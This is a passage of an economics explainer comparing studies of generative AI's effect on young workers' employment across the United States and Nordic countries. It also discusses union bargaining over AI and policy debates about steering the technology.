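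Young people's employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development and customer support, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that adoption could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in the share of jobs held by young workers. This comparison would miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they already used it.

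Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied résumés and job advertisements from 285,000 American firms. Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, while senior employment hardly changed, according to ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago. The same technology therefore seems to have reduced junior hiring at American adopters but not at Danish ones, which is the kind of difference the institutional view predicts.

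However, the two studies measure adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger infer it from job advertisements that mention generative AI, while the Danish study counts any workplace where staff say their employer encourages the use of chatbots. A firm that recruits AI specialists has probably changed more than one that lets its accountants use ChatGPT. Job protection is unlikely to explain the different results, because hiring and firing costs are about as low in Denmark as in the United States.

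Humlum and Vestergaard could compare Danish occupations with different pay systems. Teachers' pay depends on central agreements, while software developers and marketing staff mostly bargain individually. The effect of chatbots on earnings was close to zero in all these occupations. However, the margins of error for single occupations are wide, and there is not yet an effect on pay that institutions could change.

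A study that stopped in December 2024 could have missed most of the effect in any country. The Danes in the survey were using chatbots of the GPT-4 generation, which answered questions and drafted text. AI agents that can carry out a whole programming task spread only in 2025 and 2026. The American payroll gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. In the national household survey that Meng and Chen also use, the relative decline was about 2% before July 2025 and 12% in the following fifteen months, though the later figure shrinks to 2% when the data are averaged another way.

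### Four Nordic countries, similar unions

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses newer data, covering all private-sector employees in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. Employment fell among young software developers, but there was no clear decline among young workers across all the most exposed occupations. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports on a second study, with data back to 2015, whose estimated effects on young people are small and not statistically significant. Roberto Iacono, one of the study's two economists, nevertheless sees a tendency for exposed jobs to become harder to enter.

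Slow adoption does not explain the contrast with America, because Norwegians are among the world's heaviest users of AI. Higher interest rates alone do not produce the American pattern either, since Norway's central bank raised its rate from zero to 4.5% between 2021 and 2024. Norway's strong job protection and centralised wage agreements could still explain the difference. But Hernæs and Kostøl treat everyone from 21 to 30 as one group, and in the American data the gap is 18 points at ages 22 to 25 and only 5 at ages 26 to 30. Combining the two age groups would show a weaker effect even if Norway were exactly like America.

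*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026) repeated the American analysis on Finnish population data and found no systematic displacement of young people. It suggests that "structural and policy factors" probably explain this, but a study of one country cannot test that.

Evidence from Sweden complicates the view that institutions decide what AI does to workers. Hernæs and Kostøl cite Swedish research that compared workers within the same employers up to mid-2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 5.5%, while that of the oldest workers rose by 1.3%. As in America, employers mostly left posts unfilled. ProMarket concludes that the hiring freeze is appearing "across institutional settings". The table shows the results alongside rounded figures for union membership.

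| Country | Share of employees in unions | Young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A tenth | 19% shortfall by June 2026 |
| Sweden | Two thirds | 5.5% relative fall by mid-2025 |
| Denmark | Two thirds | Fall in several occupations by the end of 2024, no steeper where employers encouraged chatbots |
| Norway | Half | No clear gap by February 2026 |
| Finland | Over half | No systematic effect |

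Union membership cannot explain why there were declines in Sweden and Denmark but not in Norway or Finland. It may still explain why the American decline is larger, but the American figure is also a year newer than the Swedish one and is based on a different method.

Much of the contrast between the United States and Europe disappears when both are measured the same way. In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) applied one method to large firms in the United States and the European Union, using online résumés up to October 2025. In both places, early-career employment fell more in jobs exposed to AI, and the declines were similar in size after accounting for firm-wide shocks. Large firms may behave alike everywhere, and the EU average hides differences between countries such as Finland and Spain. Still, this is the fairest transatlantic comparison so far, and it does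 not support the view that institutions decide what AI does to workers.

### Does job protection make it worse?

Only two studies directly test whether AI's effect varies with labour institutions, and both results are discouraging. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) describes an analysis by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. Advertisements for occupations with many tasks exposed to AI fell by 6.1% on average after ChatGPT appeared, and by more in countries with stricter employment protection. A firm that does not know whether AI will be able to do a job in three years has good reason not to hire someone for it whom it cannot easily dismiss.

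However, job advertisements can fall without any fall in employment. If workers in well-protected countries stay in their jobs because they are nervous about AI, firms there have fewer vacancies to advertise. Countries with strict protection also differ from others in many other ways, and the study finds smaller declines in advertisements where digital infrastructure is better.

Within the United States, Meng and Chen divided the labour market by the level of union membership before the decline began. The relative fall in young people's employment was about 6% larger where membership was above the median. They warn that this does not show that bargaining caused the difference, and they made the comparison only after they knew the main results. They also compared states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay union fees. The difference between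 these two groups of states was almost exactly zero, with a margin of about six points either way.

Both results fit the theory that Haapanala and colleagues proposed for robots, in which unions protect people who have jobs and employers adjust by hiring fewer newcomers. The results are not enough to conclude that unions make AI worse for young workers. But the early American and Swedish losses came from jobs that firms never filled, and laws against unfair dismissal don't protect people who were not hired.

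### What unions have obtained

Unions have begun to bargain over AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a European survey in which 20% of service-sector unions had an agreement on AI with an organisation or a whole sector, and 42% were in talks or negotiations.

The best-known agreement ended the 148-day Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Under it, text produced by AI does not count as literary material or source material, which protects writers' pay and credit. Without this rule, a studio could generate a rough script with AI and pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to use it and must tell them if any material it gives them came from AI. The two sides left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts.

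These terms govern how a studio treats the writers it hires, but they do not require it to hire any. According to the Writers Guild, television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season. Studios were making fewer series and the strikes had halted production, so the fall is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Any jobs the contract saved would also be hard to detect in these figures.

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went further and bargained over the number of jobs. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they won a six-year contract that raises pay by about 62% and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Ports may install semi-automated cranes but must hire at least one more worker for each crane they add. Although the contract covers cranes rather than chatbots, it is the clearest recent case of a union deciding which machines an employer may use. The theory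 of hold-up suggests that ports will probably buy fewer cranes if they must hire someone for each new one. Few groups of workers could win such terms, because few can stop so much trade so quickly.

Belgian unions rely on a right to be consulted. A national agreement from 1983 requires employers with at least 50 staff to inform employees in writing and consult them at least three months before introducing technology with major effects on work. An employer that fails to do so and then dismisses someone because of the technology owes that person three months' pay. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes how talks in Belgian banking and insurance have linked AI to this agreement and to the sectors' training funds. The employer still makes the decision, but workers learn of it early enough to bargain over retraining.

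None of these agreements has a natural comparison group, such as similar writers or dockworkers who faced the same technology without a contract. They show that organised workers can influence how employers use AI. No one has measured whether the members end up better off or what happens to people outside the union.

### Should governments steer AI?

Acemoglu, Johnson and the MIT labour economist David Autor want governments to influence the kinds of AI that companies build. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), they argue that the same advances could give a nurse or an electrician the knowledge to take on harder work, or could replace people. They think the industry focuses too much on replacement, because the tax system favours it and many researchers treat matching human performance as the goal. They propose taxing labour and equipment more equally, publicly funding research on tools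 that assist workers, limiting workplace surveillance, and creating a federal body of AI experts. Those experts could advise on purchases for schools and hospitals, where governments buy enough to shape the market.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' best evidence comes from comparing different uses of AI. They used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more. Where working with the AI was more common, there was no such decline, and employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster.

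But the same chatbot served both purposes, and users and their employers chose between them, not the engineers who designed the model. If that is typical, subsidies for a different kind of AI research may matter less than the factors that shape how firms use existing AI, such as taxes, training and how much say staff have in the decision.

In *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb doubt that anyone can separate technologies that replace workers from those that assist them, because a machine that automates one person's skill often assists somebody else. London taxi drivers spent years memorising the streets. Satellite navigation made that skill far less valuable and allowed many people without it to earn a living by driving. A policy against automation would have protected the taxi drivers at the expense of the newcomers, who were mostly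 worse off to begin with.

Supporters of steering can reply that the effects on a particular job may still be predictable. Klein Teeselink and Carey's results, as King's College London reports them, suggest that when AI takes over the routine part of a job, such as a personnel officer's paperwork, the remaining work needs more expertise and pay rises. They also suggest that pay falls when AI takes over the expert part, as with junior software engineers. An agency could use this rule to judge a product before buying it. But in the taxi example, the same change lowers the old experts' pay and creates openings for others, so someone would still have to decide whose interests come first.

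Noah Smith complained that he could not find a union or government that had ever redirected a company's technology for workers' sake. The dockworkers' contract is a partial counterexample. It changed which cranes ports may install by keeping a machine out, but it did not lead to a better one.

The Economic Policy Institute also rejects steering, but from the other side of the debate. Bivens and Zipperer argue that talk of technology is used to excuse policies that weakened workers, and that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position in general. Their approach is practical because the right to organise, a higher minimum wage and low unemployment help workers whatever the technology turns out to be, whereas nobody could have written good rules in 2022 for the AI of 2026. Workers with power can also judge for themselves which tools help them.

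The early data suggest a weakness in that argument. The people losing out so far are mostly job applicants, who have no employer to bargain with and no vote in the union. Of the three remedies, only low unemployment helps them directly, because it makes firms compete for beginners. A higher minimum wage would do little for would-be programmers, since programming jobs pay well above it. Stronger unions may or may not help them, since the results for robots conflict.

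### If AI could do most of the work

Bargaining power depends on the employer losing something when workers walk out. When the machine in the earlier example did the whole job for £55 a day, the two sides could still agree on a wage between £50 and £55, because the worker could earn only £50 elsewhere. If AI did the job for £40, no wage would suit both sides, however strong the union, and a strike would only hasten the replacement.

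In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from firms to whole societies. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill those roles, that pressure would fade, even if the laws on voting and union rights didn't change. On this argument, the institutions that Frey, Acemoglu and Johnson rely on are partly a product of technology that depended on people.

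Smith is more hopeful. In a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*, he argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power stayed scarce. Firms would reserve computing power for the tasks where it is most valuable and hire people for the rest, much as a lawyer who types fast still employs a typist. But *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, presents a model in which wages can rise for years as machines take over more tasks, then collapse once hardly any are left that only people can do.

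The disagreement depends largely on how cheap and plentiful computing becomes, which labour law does not determine. Smith concedes that AI might outbid people for energy, and that governments might then have to reserve some for human needs. Workers would have to secure that reserve as voters or as part-owners of the machines, since they could not win it by striking.
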